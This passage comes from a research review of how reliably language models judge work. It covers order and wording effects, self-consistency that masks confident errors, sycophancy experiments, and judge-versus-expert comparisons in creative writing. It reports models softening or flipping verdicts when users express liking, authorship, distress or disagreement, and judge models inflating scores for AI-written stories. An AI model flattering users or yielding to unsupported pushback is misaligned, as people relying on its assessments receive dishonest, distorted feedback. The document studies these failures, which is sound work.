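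The order of the answers may also explain some of the flips at temperature zero. The flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, but on one task it was still 50%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to small variations in the computing. Such variations can change borderline verdicts, including one or two of the seven that Tamba tested. But if the experiment was still shuffling the answers, a model that always picked the first one would also produce a flip rate of about 50%.

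*Distill, Debate, Discover* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether two recent models' verdicts on research proposals change with the order in which the proposals are shown. Four AI systems each wrote a proposal on each of 100 topics in language technology. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 then compared every pair of proposals in both orders, choosing a winner or a tie on each of five criteria. The first two columns of figures show how often a model's verdict stayed the same when the order was reversed. The last column shows how often the two models agreed when they saw the same pair in the same order.

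| Criterion | GPT-5.6 Sol unchanged | Claude Opus 4.8 unchanged | The two models agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significance | 83% | 73% | 71% |
| Clarity | 91% | 74% | 69% |
| Feasibility | 92% | 82% | 83% |
| Expected effectiveness | 91% | 86% | 83% |
| Novelty | 90% | 88% | 87% |

A second version of the experiment, in which one of the systems drew on a different collection of papers, gave similar results. Of these criteria, significance is perhaps the closest to whether an idea is worth pursuing. Claude changed its verdict on significance for more than a quarter of the pairs, although the researchers had not selected the proposals to be close in quality.

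Some of these changes would have happened without the reversal. Each model judged each pair only once in each order, so the results don't separate order effects from ordinary variation between runs. With two options and a flip rate of $f$, two runs disagree with probability $2f(1-f)$, so chance alone would produce Claude's result on significance only if the flip rate were about 16%. Smyth and colleagues measured a rate of just 2.3% for the same model, but on a more clear-cut task. Order probably accounts for some of the changes, and a second run in the same order would have shown how many.

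Ma and colleagues compared their own system, InsightAgents, with its closest rival, AI Scientist-v2. InsightAgents won on clarity 77% of the time when GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge and 34% of the time when Claude Opus 4.8 was, counting a tie as half a win. Asking one of these models to judge the same pair repeatedly would have measured its preference more precisely, but wouldn't have shown that the other model leaned the opposite way.

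The wording of the instructions can also affect a model's verdict. Yagubyan wrote two versions of the same instructions, one beginning "You are an impartial judge" and the other asking the model to act as a fair evaluator. Both models judged ten tasks 20 times under each version, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Phrasing may not explain all of these changes, because the second version also asked for step-by-step work, and the majority could have changed by chance on tasks where the model was almost evenly split. The result still suggests that a verdict depends on how the question is worded as well as on which model answers it. The founder might usually get one answer to "Is this plan sound?" and another to "Is this plan any good?", even over many runs of each.

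### Scoring, comparing and going in circles

A user with two drafts can ask a model to score each one or to choose between them, and the two methods can disagree. In Yagubyan's experiment, the models' average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, yet on many tasks the models chose one answer almost every time. Some of those choices may reflect real differences that a ten-point scale is too coarse to capture. But tasks with almost equal scores often had high flip rates, which suggests that the models sometimes picked a winner only because they had been asked to.

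Wang, Song and colleagues, in *TrustJudge*, counted how often a model's scores contradicted its own direct comparisons. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the response with the lower score won the direct comparison 23.3% of the time. They attribute part of this to whole-number scores, which lose information. Suppose a model gives one draft a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4, and almost always gives another draft a 7. The most likely score for both is 7, but the first draft has a higher average, 7.4. Using averages of this kind reduced the contradictions to 14.9%, so whole-number scoring explains some of them but not most.

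Comparisons can also contradict each other. A model may prefer draft A to draft B, B to C, and C to A, which leaves no best draft. The winner then depends on which two drafts the founder compares first. If she compares A with B and then puts the winner against C, she ends up with C, but if she starts with B and C, she ends up with A.

Gupta and Kumar, in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, used four judge models to look for such circles among summaries of the same document. Average violation rates were only 0.8% to 4.1%, yet between 33% and 67% of documents had at least one circle, because the number of groups of three grows quickly with the number of items. Three drafts form a single group, but eight form $\binom{8}{3} = 56$. If 2% of groups were circular, independently of one another, the chance of at least one circle among eight drafts would be $1 - 0.98^{56}$, or about 68%. The groups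 overlap, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a circle is likely among eight drafts, though not among three.

Gupta and Kumar also calculated how wide a range of scores a judge would have to give to include the correct score at a chosen rate. On a five-point scale, the range averaged about 3 scores for relevance, 3.9 for coherence and 4.9 for fluency. The fluency range covered almost the whole scale, so it was of almost no use. Haldar and Hockenmaier used the same collection of summaries with different models and also found fluency especially unreliable, with very low agreement between runs. The quality being judged may therefore affect reliability as much as the choice of model does.

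### Whether the reasons repeat

Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, tested whether a model that repeats its verdict also repeats its reasons. This matters because people often trust a verdict for the explanation that comes with it. Four models answered yes-or-no questions about 320 performance reviews and career statements that the same models had written in other runs. They answered each question 90 times at temperature zero, with a short justification each time.

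Verdicts on the same question agreed more than 99% of the time on average. To compare the justifications, Shergadwala used software to extract the main piece of evidence from each, such as a number, quotation or claim, and to group the pieces that meant the same thing. Shergadwala then measured the stability of the reasons as the share of runs whose evidence fell in the largest group.

| Question | Share of runs giving the most common reason |
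|---|---|
| Does the review use the required phrase about areas for growth? | 99% |
| Is the headline a punchy slogan? | 83% |
| Does the career statement show empathy? | 53% |
| Is its tone motivational? | 47% |
| Is its vision action-oriented? | 35% |
| Is the review within 200 words? | 19% |

The word-count result is the clearest sign of a problem. The models agreed that the review was within the limit but cited different word counts, such as 185 and 192, so most of those counts must have been wrong. Differing reasons for subjective verdicts are harder to assess. One run might call a statement action-oriented because it contains "transform", and another because it contains "lead". Shergadwala's method treats these as different reasons, although both could be valid.

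The stability of the verdicts is less impressive because some of the questions had nearly the same answer for every document. A model that said "yes" to everything would also have scored close to 100% for stability. Shergadwala suggests that the models may sometimes have settled on "yes" and then made up evidence to support it. The required format put the justification before the answer, so if the models followed that order, they reached the same verdict after writing very different justifications. That fits the earlier evidence that a model can lean toward a verdict before it writes any reasoning.

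The founder learns something when the model's reasons change, even if its verdict stays the same. If the model calls her plan weak in five separate conversations but gives an unrelated reason each time, she has five things to check and little evidence that any one of them produced the verdict.

### Whether agreement is a sign of being right

The largest of these studies asked whether a model's agreement with itself shows that it is correct. In Ding's study, 53 participants from a graduate computer science course collected 265,000 answers from three models in the GPT-4.1 family, asking every question 50 times. Some questions were difficult science questions with four options, and others were competition mathematics problems whose answers could be any whole number from 0 to 999.

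Ding measured agreement on each question as the share of the 50 answers that matched the most common one, then compared it with whether that answer was right. The rank correlation was positive for every model on both kinds of question but weak, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59. A value of 0 would mean that agreement and correctness don't rise together at all, and 1 would mean that they rise together perfectly. The full GPT-4.1 had the highest agreement on the science questions, but its agreement predicted correctness less well than that of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini.

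| Measure | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement, science | 82% | 89% |
| Majority answer correct, science | 52% | 48% |
| Correlation of agreement with correctness, science | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Correlation of agreement with correctness, mathematics | 0.52 | 0.31 |

GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the science questions, whether it was right or wrong. When agreement is high on almost every question, you can't use it to tell good answers from bad ones. On 28% of the science questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tested it, compared with 14% for the smaller model. Ding later repeated part of the comparison with fixed versions of both models and a single prompt. GPT-4.1 was again more consistent, and both were right on 48% of the questions.

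A model can be confidently wrong across repeated runs because every run draws on the same probabilities. If a wrong option has a 90% chance of being chosen, it will turn up in about 45 of 50 runs.

In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used Ding's data to test how much of the false agreement this explanation accounts for. For each question, they estimated how often the model chose each wrong answer, using only the runs of other participants. They then simulated independent draws with those probabilities and measured how much the simulated wrong answers agreed. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the real agreement on the science questions and 59% to 78% on the mathematics questions. In a separate test of five open models, the simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement. A stable tendency to choose particular wrong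 answers is therefore enough to explain most of the false agreement, at least when there are only a few options.

Neither study establishes why a model favours one answer. Ding suggests that training a model to be more helpful may concentrate its probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right. Ding also shuffled the options in the science questions and found that part of the agreement came from the model favouring certain positions in the list.

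The GPT-4.1 models are now old, but Ding found similar overconfidence in a smaller check on three Claude models, including Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable of the three. Ding also found that only the two smaller Claude models chose the same wrong answers as the GPT models more often than chance would predict. Models from different developers can therefore also agree because they share an error.

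Agreement between runs was a better sign of a correct answer on the mathematics problems than on the science questions, perhaps because runs that get a mathematics problem wrong can give hundreds of different answers. The verdict on the meal-kit plan can only be "promising" or "weak", so it is more like the science questions.

Asking the model how confident it feels may not help much either. On 50 of the science questions, GPT-4.1 mini's agreement across runs had a correlation of 0.31 with correctness, compared with 0.21 for its stated confidence. Ding obtained usable confidence figures for only 39 of those questions, though, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Telling GPT-4.1 mini to think step by step helped more, lowering the error rate among its high-agreement science answers from 39% to 28%.

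## Experiments on how the verdict changes with what the user says

In most of the experiments so far, the model received the work and a neutral question, but real users often say more. The founder might mention that she wrote the plan herself, that she already has doubts about it or that she has had a terrible week. Researchers can measure the effect of such remarks by varying them while keeping the work the same.

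### The same work with a different remark

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, introduced the usual test of feedback sycophancy. They asked five chatbots to comment on mathematics solutions, arguments and poems, first without giving an opinion and then with an added remark, such as "I really like the poem", "I wrote the poem", "I really dislike the poem" or "I did not write the poem". GPT-4 judged whether each new comment was more positive than the original. The chatbots' comments tended to be more positive when the user claimed to like the work or to have written it, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it. The problem is clearest with the mathematics solutions, because liking a solution doesn't make it correct.

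*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) repeated the test with GPT-5.4-mini, a recent small model. It tested the model with no special instructions and with instructions to be objective, to be gently supportive, or to agree almost no matter what. GPT-4o compared the feedback given with and without each remark, in both orders. The table shows how often, leaving out ties, the feedback that followed the remark was more positive.

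| User's remark | No special instructions | Objective | Supportive | Eager to please |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I really like" | 94.7% | 65.2% | 91.6% | 90.4% |
| "I wrote" | 79.5% | 64.4% | 81.1% | 80.8% |
| "I did not write" | 45.6% | 48.0% | 39.1% | 37.6% |
| "I really dislike" | 2.2% | 7.1% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Two comments on the same work will differ a little even when the user makes the same request twice, so if a remark had no effect, the comment that followed it would be the more positive one about 50% of the time. "I did not write" is close to this neutral point, while "I really like" and "I really dislike" move the feedback strongly in opposite directions.

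These percentages show how reliably the tone changes, but not by how much. A rough conversion is possible if the positivity of the feedback varies between runs along a bell curve with standard deviation $s$. If a remark raises the average positivity by $d$, then

$$P(\text{more positive}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{s\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. The $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both comments vary. With no effect, $d$ is 0 and the probability is 50%. A result of 94.7% corresponds to a rise of about 2.3 standard deviations, 79.5% to a rise of 1.2, and 2.2% to a fall of 2.8. The changes are therefore large compared with the ordinary variation between runs, but that variation may itself be small. Leaving out ties also makes the effect look stronger. If half of the comparisons had been ties, for example, the feedback after "I really like"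 would have been more positive in only about 47% of all comparisons.

The objective instructions told the model to judge claims on their merits, point out flawed assumptions without being asked and skip unnecessary praise. They greatly reduced the effect of "I really like" and "I wrote", but didn't remove it. They reduced the effect of "I really dislike" much less, and feedback was still more negative after that phrase in about 93% of comparisons. This may be because the instructions discouraged agreement and praise but gave the model no particular reason to defend work that its user had criticised. A founder who apologises for her plan when she introduces it could therefore get an unfairly harsh verdict even from a chatbot with these instructions.

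Asking GPT-5.4-mini to please the user did not make its verdicts on work the user liked any more favorable. It already favored such work about as consistently as it could.

### Whether people wrote better with franker feedback

Naveed and Fain then tested whether these differences matter to people trying to improve their own writing. They randomly assigned 198 people in the United States to one of the four versions of the model. Each person wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. Participants wrote a first draft alone, asked the model for feedback at least twice, and made the revisions themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored every draft from 0 to 5, with no information about which version had given the feedback or whether the draft was first or final.

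Scores rose by 0.30 points on average. The gain was 0.34 with the objective version and 0.24 with the version most eager to please, but there was no detectable difference in the final emails after adjusting for the quality of the first drafts. People who used the objective version added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with 9 for those who used the model without special instructions.

This is weak evidence that flattery does no harm. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the objective version and the ordinary one ran from −0.13 to 0.18 points. People using the ordinary version improved by only 0.29 points, so the objective version could have increased the improvement by more than half without the study detecting it. The tasks were also easy. Nearly two-thirds of the participants described their English as advanced, and a complaint about headphones offers few chances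 to make the structural mistakes that can ruin a novel or a business plan. All four versions had the same extra instructions for giving feedback on things such as clarity, grammar and missing requirements, so even the most flattering one may have pointed out problems. In addition, no person marked the emails.

In a second study, 200 other people discussed social media moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics with one of the four versions. They changed their stated opinion in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions. They liked the objective version least. On five-point scales, they rated it 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the version most eager to please, and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary version. Their confidence in their own opinion fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and in 3.6%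 with the ordinary one.

The objective version was also the hardest to talk out of a correct answer. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for wrong answers to factual questions, the objective version's final accuracy was 81.9%, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version. On a separate set of questions without any pressure, all four versions scored between 53% and 55%. People may have disliked the objective version's cooler manner rather than its disagreement, because its instructions also called for brevity and little praise. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects.

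### Whose work it is, and how the user feels

A user can also influence the verdict without expressing any opinion of the work. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models judge a stranger more severely than the user. It used 200 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Seven models first assessed each post's narrator as a third party, under five neutral wordings, and the researchers took the majority verdict. The models then received the same post as a message from the user.

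When a model had found the narrator at fault as a stranger, it often didn't repeat that judgement when the narrator was the user. The share of critical verdicts that disappeared ranged from 27.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 46.3% for Llama 3.3 70B. The reverse change, from clearing the stranger to blaming the user, happened in 4.0% of cases for Llama and never for Claude. Variation between runs should produce some changes in both directions, so it is unlikely to explain such a lopsided result.

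Part of the gap may come from the experiment's design. The researchers asked for an assessment when the post was about a stranger but not when it came from the user, so some models may have responded to the story instead of judging it. A founder who asks outright whether her plan is any good would probably miss fewer of the critical verdicts.

Li and colleagues also told the models about the user's mood, either in background instructions or through an earlier message from the user. This made most models withhold more criticism, and loneliness and distress had the largest effects. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate of sycophancy on the Reddit disputes rose by 17 to 25 percentage points. The models often avoided giving a judgement rather than taking the user's side. If a writer mentions a bad month and the model replies only with praise for their courage in sharing a manuscript, it hasn't given an opinion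 of the manuscript.

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with people who had answered the same requests for personal advice. The models validated the user's feelings in 72% of replies, against 22% for the people, and accepted the user's framing of the problem in 88%, against 60%. Accepting the framing matters in business too. If the founder asks how to win her first thousand subscribers, a useful adviser might first question whether a thousand households in her city would pay for meal kits.

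Some human advisers may be too blunt to be a good standard, so Cheng and colleagues also used a test that doesn't depend on how much comfort people usually offer. They took 1,591 disputes in which Reddit users had sided with the narrator, and had GPT-4o retell each one from the other person's point of view. The models then judged whether the narrator of each version was at fault. On average, they cleared both parties in 48% of disputes, with rates ranging from 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for Llama 3 8B. Clearing both may be correct in some disputes, even though the Reddit users had picked a side in every one. If two co-founders each described the same quarrel over strategy to such a chatbot, it could tell both that they weren't at fault.

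Most of these tests concern private life, and models may over-validate users less when the subject is work. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, gave ten current models 20 real conflicts, half from work and half from private life, and collected five replies per conflict from each model. The same ten models then rated how far each reply over-validated the user. They rated replies about work as less over-validating than replies about private life (p = 0.023). Whether a conflict was about a task or a relationship made no detectable difference.

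The researchers used only ten conflicts of each kind, so the result could depend on which ones they chose. They also took the private conflicts from a Reddit forum for ranting and the work conflicts from earlier research, so the private ones may have been more heated. And a quarrel with a colleague is quite different from a business plan. The finding gives the founder some reason to expect less flattery about her plan than about a quarrel with her sister, but it doesn't rule out flattery.

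Yu and Rau also had about 1,000 people rate replies written at five levels, from critical to effusive. Participants trusted neutral or mildly supportive replies most, and trusted replies less when the praise became excessive. This seems to conflict with the discussion study by Naveed and Fain, in which the version most eager to please scored about as well as the ordinary one. But Yu and Rau's participants read prepared conflicts, while Naveed and Fain's defended their own opinions, and flattery may be harder to notice when it supports something you already believe.

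### What the chatbot remembers

Earlier conversations can still affect a verdict given in a new one, because many chatbots keep a profile of the user. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested this effect with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 students used a chatbot for their everyday questions, sending 90 messages each on average. The researchers then asked five models for advice about ten situations in which Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the user might be at fault.

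The table shows how often this happened without any history and the estimated change, in percentage points, when the model also received a student's conversations or a short profile based on them.

| Model | No history | With the conversations | With a profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
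| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |

In three of the models, the short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversations it summarised, so the information about the student is probably not the whole cause. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalise the reply, which accompanied the profile, also contributed. Even made-up conversations unrelated to the student raised the rate by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

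The results for GPT 5.1 show that memory doesn't always make a model more agreeable. But if the founder's chatbot remembers how excited she was about the meal kits last month, her two conversations weren't neutral, even though she typed the same question in both.

### Pushing back after the verdict

Many users who dislike a verdict argue with it. Sharma and colleagues replied to chatbots' answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" One of the models, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Newer models are less likely to give in to a single mild challenge. When Naveed and Fain ran a version of this test, GPT-5.4-mini changed to a wrong answer in 4.2% of cases when instructed to be objective and 15.4% when instructed to please.

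In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested whether a counterargument succeeds on its merits. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions and paired each model's answer with an opposing argument by another model. In one condition, the opposing argument arrived as the user's reply. In the other, the model saw both arguments together and chose the better one. On average, the models adopted the opposing answer 56.1% of the time when it came from the user and 43.6% when they compared the two arguments. The gap was widest for Llama 3.3 70B, at 86.0% and 56.5%. Only GPT-4o mini adopted the opposing answer more often when comparing the arguments.

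The argument was the same in both conditions, so the difference must come from how it was presented to the model. When two answers are shown together, the model's task is to choose between them. A reply from the user is also the latest message in the conversation, and it shows that the person the model is supposed to help disagrees with its answer. A model trained to act on what its users say may give weight to the disagreement itself. The experiment doesn't separate these influences, but another of its results suggests that the user's phrasing matters a great deal. When the researchers presented only the letter of another answer and asked the models to assess it, the models adopted it 24.1% of the time. When the user wrote "The answer should be C", they adopted it 84.5% of the time, although neither message gave a reason. Some models may have read the second message as an instruction.

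When a model switches its answer this easily, the switch is only weak evidence that the user is right. After the bare assertion, the models switched in 92.9% of cases where they had been wrong and the user was right, but also in 75.7% of cases where they had been right and the user was wrong. By Bayes' rule, a switch multiplies the odds that the user is right by 92.9/75.7, or about 1.2. When the models compared the two arguments side by side, the rates were about 56% and 31%, which gives a factor of 1.8. If the founder objects to "weak" and the chatbot then calls her plan "promising", she has learned very little about the plan. These questions all had a correct answer, and a model may switch even more easily on a matter of taste, where it has less basis for keeping its first verdict.

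### Where the tendency comes from

Developers usually train a chatbot in at least three stages. The model first learns to continue ordinary text, then imitates examples of good replies, and finally learns to produce the kind of reply that people prefer when they compare two. The usual explanation of sycophancy is that people prefer replies that agree with them, so the model learns to agree during the last stage.

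There is evidence that people prefer replies that agree with them. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 rate 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, then used those features to predict which reply people had preferred. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favoured truthful replies. In collections of advice, Cheng and colleagues found that preferred replies validated the user 38% of the time, compared with 33% for rejected ones.

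Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested the explanation more directly. They took three small open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training, and gave each copy three tests of sycophancy. Before learning from preferences, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did afterwards. Learning from preferences raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On the ELEPHANT questions, for example, the model Tülu 3's score rose from 47.5% to 74.5% when it learned from example replies, then fell to 73.7% when it learned from preferences.

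This shows when these models became sycophantic, but it doesn't rule out human preferences as a cause. Larger models that had already been trained on preferences wrote many of the example replies, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the small models could have learned people's taste for agreement from them. Some scores also had little room to rise. One model already sided with the user's opinions 91.8% of the time before the last stage of training, so the comparison can't show how training on preferences would have affected a model that started out even-handed.

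The two accounts are therefore compatible. People reward agreement, and models can also learn to agree by imitation before anyone rates their replies. If both are true, a developer who changes only the final stage of training will probably leave much of the problem in place. However, none of the three tests involved feedback on a piece of work, so flattery of the user's writing may have a different origin.

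### When a changed verdict is justified

Some changes of verdict are reasonable. If the founder mentions that she managed a courier company for ten years, the chatbot should put more trust in her estimate of delivery costs. Even "I really dislike this poem" is weak evidence about the poem, since poems are partly meant to please readers. A remark can also show what kind of help the user wants. Someone sharing a first poem may need encouragement and one thing to fix, while an editor with a hundred submissions needs to know whether to reject each one.

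A beginner may deserve a gentler tone and a shorter list of faults, but an incorrect proof is still incorrect if its author is proud of it. Tests that only compare how positive the comments are can't distinguish a gentler tone from a more favorable verdict.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested whether models treat a user's claim as evidence. Four recent models read a claim that supported a wrong answer, then answered a factual question that they normally got right. The researchers attributed the claim to the user, to a neutral third party or to a more credible source, such as an expert. The models followed credible sources much more often than they followed the user. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer tended to give the source's answer. The results also changed little when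 the models expected only an independent grader, not the user, to see the answer. This is hard to explain if models agree with users only to win their approval.

But the models did give the user some unjustified extra weight, following an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party.

In a further test, half of the suggested answers were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a credible source, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also ignored a great deal of good information. A chatbot that discounts the founder's enthusiasm may also discount a genuine quotation from a courier. Shapira and colleagues studied factual questions, though, and their explanation fits praise less well. Whether the user wrote a poem has no bearing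 on whether it is good, so a model that rates it higher after reading "I wrote this" can't be responding to evidence.

Someone still has to decide how much change in a verdict is too much, and researchers have seldom asked users. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed how studies measure sycophancy and found that none had measured whether people perceived the replies as sycophantic. They also argue that the line between sycophancy and ordinary personalisation is unclear, and recommend a more neutral term, such as "agreeableness bias", when no human judgement is involved.

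Later work has answered part of this criticism. Yu and Rau asked people directly whether replies seemed to flatter them, and Li and colleagues had three people check a sample of the verdicts that a model had extracted from the replies. But those three people judged only what each reply said about the user's behaviour, not whether a softer reply was inappropriate. Naveed and Fain used only GPT-4o to judge which comments were more positive in their feedback test. Nobody asked poets or founders whether they considered the difference flattery or tact.

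## Comparisons with expert readers of creative writing

A chatbot can judge a story poorly even if it ignores everything its user says about the story. To test whether its verdicts are valid, researchers compare them with those of editors, literary agents, writing teachers and other experienced readers. These readers disagree with one another, which limits how closely any judge can match them.

### How far expert readers agree

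*Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) adapts the Torrance tests, which psychologists use to measure creative thinking, into 14 yes-or-no questions about a short story, such as whether the characters feel developed and whether the story has a subtext. The researchers took 12 stories from *The New Yorker* and had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each write 12 stories from one-sentence summaries of the plots. Ten experts, including creative writing professors, literary agents and trained writers, judged the 48 stories without knowing who had written them. Three experts read each story.

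The experts' agreement on individual tests averaged 0.41 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure similar to Cohen's kappa but for more than two raters. It ranged from 0.27 for coherence to 0.66 for originality of theme. The experts agreed more on how many of the 14 tests a story passed, with a correlation of 0.69.

Even these figures probably overstate how well experts would agree about an ordinary draft. The *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7% of the tests, while the three models' stories passed between 8.7% and 30.0%, so experts could often agree just by recognizing the professional stories. If each expert had answered yes at random with probability $p$, the average pass rate for the story's source, two experts would agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. With the published pass rates for each question, this gives an average kappa of about 0.40, close to the observed 0.41. There is therefore little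 sign that the experts agreed on which of two stories from the same source did better on a particular question. A writer with a competent draft usually wants to know about these finer differences.

Agreement also depends on what the experts are judging. In *RAVEL* (2026), pairs of writing experts who scored AI-written texts reached a kappa of 0.71. Readers of Korean essays in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) agreed much less about creativity than about formal matters such as spelling. For summaries, *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared each of three experts with the median of the other two and found an agreement of 0.75 on whether a summary was faithful to its source, but only 0.42 on whether it covered what was relevant.

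### What the disagreement means for a judge model

Suppose that each expert's score combines an opinion that all experts share with a personal element, and that any two experts' scores have a correlation of $r$. A judge that knew the shared opinion exactly would have a correlation of $\sqrt{r}$ with a single expert. With the average of $k$ experts, its correlation would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}}$$

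If $r$ is 0.4, this perfect judge would correlate at 0.63 with one expert and 0.82 with the average of three. A fourth expert would correlate at 0.4 with each of the three and 0.52 with their average, because averaging removes some of their personal taste. A judge model that scores 0.5 against the average is therefore doing no better than a fourth expert would, even though its score is higher than the experts' correlation of 0.4 with each other.

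*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reports such a case from software work. On items that had divided the human raters, three leading models agreed with the pooled human rating at 0.50 to 0.56, while individual people agreed with each other at 0.40. On a matched comparison, however, the human figure was 0.57.

A model can still agree with experts almost as often as their disagreements with each other allow. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), pairs of experts comparing research reports agreed 58% of the time, while a judge model agreed with individual experts 68% of the time. If each expert gives the consensus view 70% of the time, two experts will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and a judge that always gave the consensus view would match each expert 70% of the time. The model was therefore close to the best possible result, but with only ten pairs of reports, its true rate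 could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%.

Some tests leave out the cases that divide experts. The creative writing part of *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) includes a pair of texts only if at least two of three professional evaluators preferred the same one and the scores differed by at least one point on a 0–3 scale. A model's high accuracy on these pairs is weak evidence of how well it judges close calls.

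### From the first judge models to newer ones

Chakrabarty and colleagues also asked the three models that had written the stories to answer their 14 questions. Average kappa with the experts' majority verdict was 0.02 for GPT-3.5, 0.04 for GPT-4 and −0.01 for Claude. These results are worse than they look because part of the task was easy. A judge that answered yes to every question about the *New Yorker* stories and no to every question about the others would have had a kappa of about 0.5 with a single expert.

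Newer models do better, at least on some questions. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested how often models chose the story that readers preferred in 2,480 pairs from Reddit. The best general-purpose model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so 73% of the time, and models trained for the task reached 78%. *CreativityPrism* (2025) uses a judge model for some of the 14 Torrance-based questions, but only where the model's answers matched the human ones well enough and the experts agreed with one another at a kappa of at least 0.4. The second condition alone rules out eight questions.

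Language models agree least with people on the qualities that depend most on a reader's response. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, had seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, score 200 short Persian literary texts that five people had also scored. On the texts by human authors, the models' average rank correlation with people was 0.40 for originality and 0.34 for overall creativity, but 0.20 for emotion and 0.07 for attractiveness. On AI-written texts, the correlation for overall creativity was 0.20. Simple statistics on the variety and rarity of the words matched people's scores for originality, fluency and elaboration about as well as the best judge model did. Many of the texts were only a sentence long, so the models may do better with a full story, which gives them more to judge.

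### When nearly every story gets full marks

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compares 100 stories by Reddit users with 100 by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A group of 115 people, some of them academics and most of them Italian speakers, rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, as did a judge model, Llama 3.3 70B. Neither the people nor the model was told who had written each story. The table gives the average scores for six of the qualities.

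| Quality | People, human stories | People, AI stories | Judge model, human stories | Judge model, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |

The difference between people's ratings of the two groups of stories was statistically significant on only two of the 11 qualities, authenticity and elaboration, and people rated the AI stories higher on both. The judge model rated the AI stories higher on all 11 qualities and gave every AI story a perfect score on six of them.

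Tutone and colleagues interpret this as strong self-preference. Llama had written none of the stories, so it would have to be a preference for text by similar models. The averages support that reading for nine of the 11 qualities, where the judge model favoured the AI stories by more than people did. On overall creativity, though, the judge model's gap was 0.10 points and people's was 0.11. Only the judge model's gap was statistically significant, largely because its scores hardly varied. The scale's maximum of 5 may also have hidden a stronger preference.

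When most scores are near the top of a scale, which is called a ceiling effect, a high score is very weak evidence of quality. The judge model gave the human stories whole-number scores for creativity that averaged 4.90 out of 5, so at most about one score in ten was below 5. Even if all of those lower scores went to the weaker half of the stories, 80% of that half would still have scored 5. A 5 would therefore multiply the odds that a story belongs to the better half by at most 1/0.8, or 1.25, which would raise a 50% chance to at most 56%.

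The judge model also ranked the human-written stories poorly. Its rank correlation with people's scores was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The people's scores were a rough standard because each story had only about two ratings, and disagreement between readers would have lowered these correlations even for a good judge.

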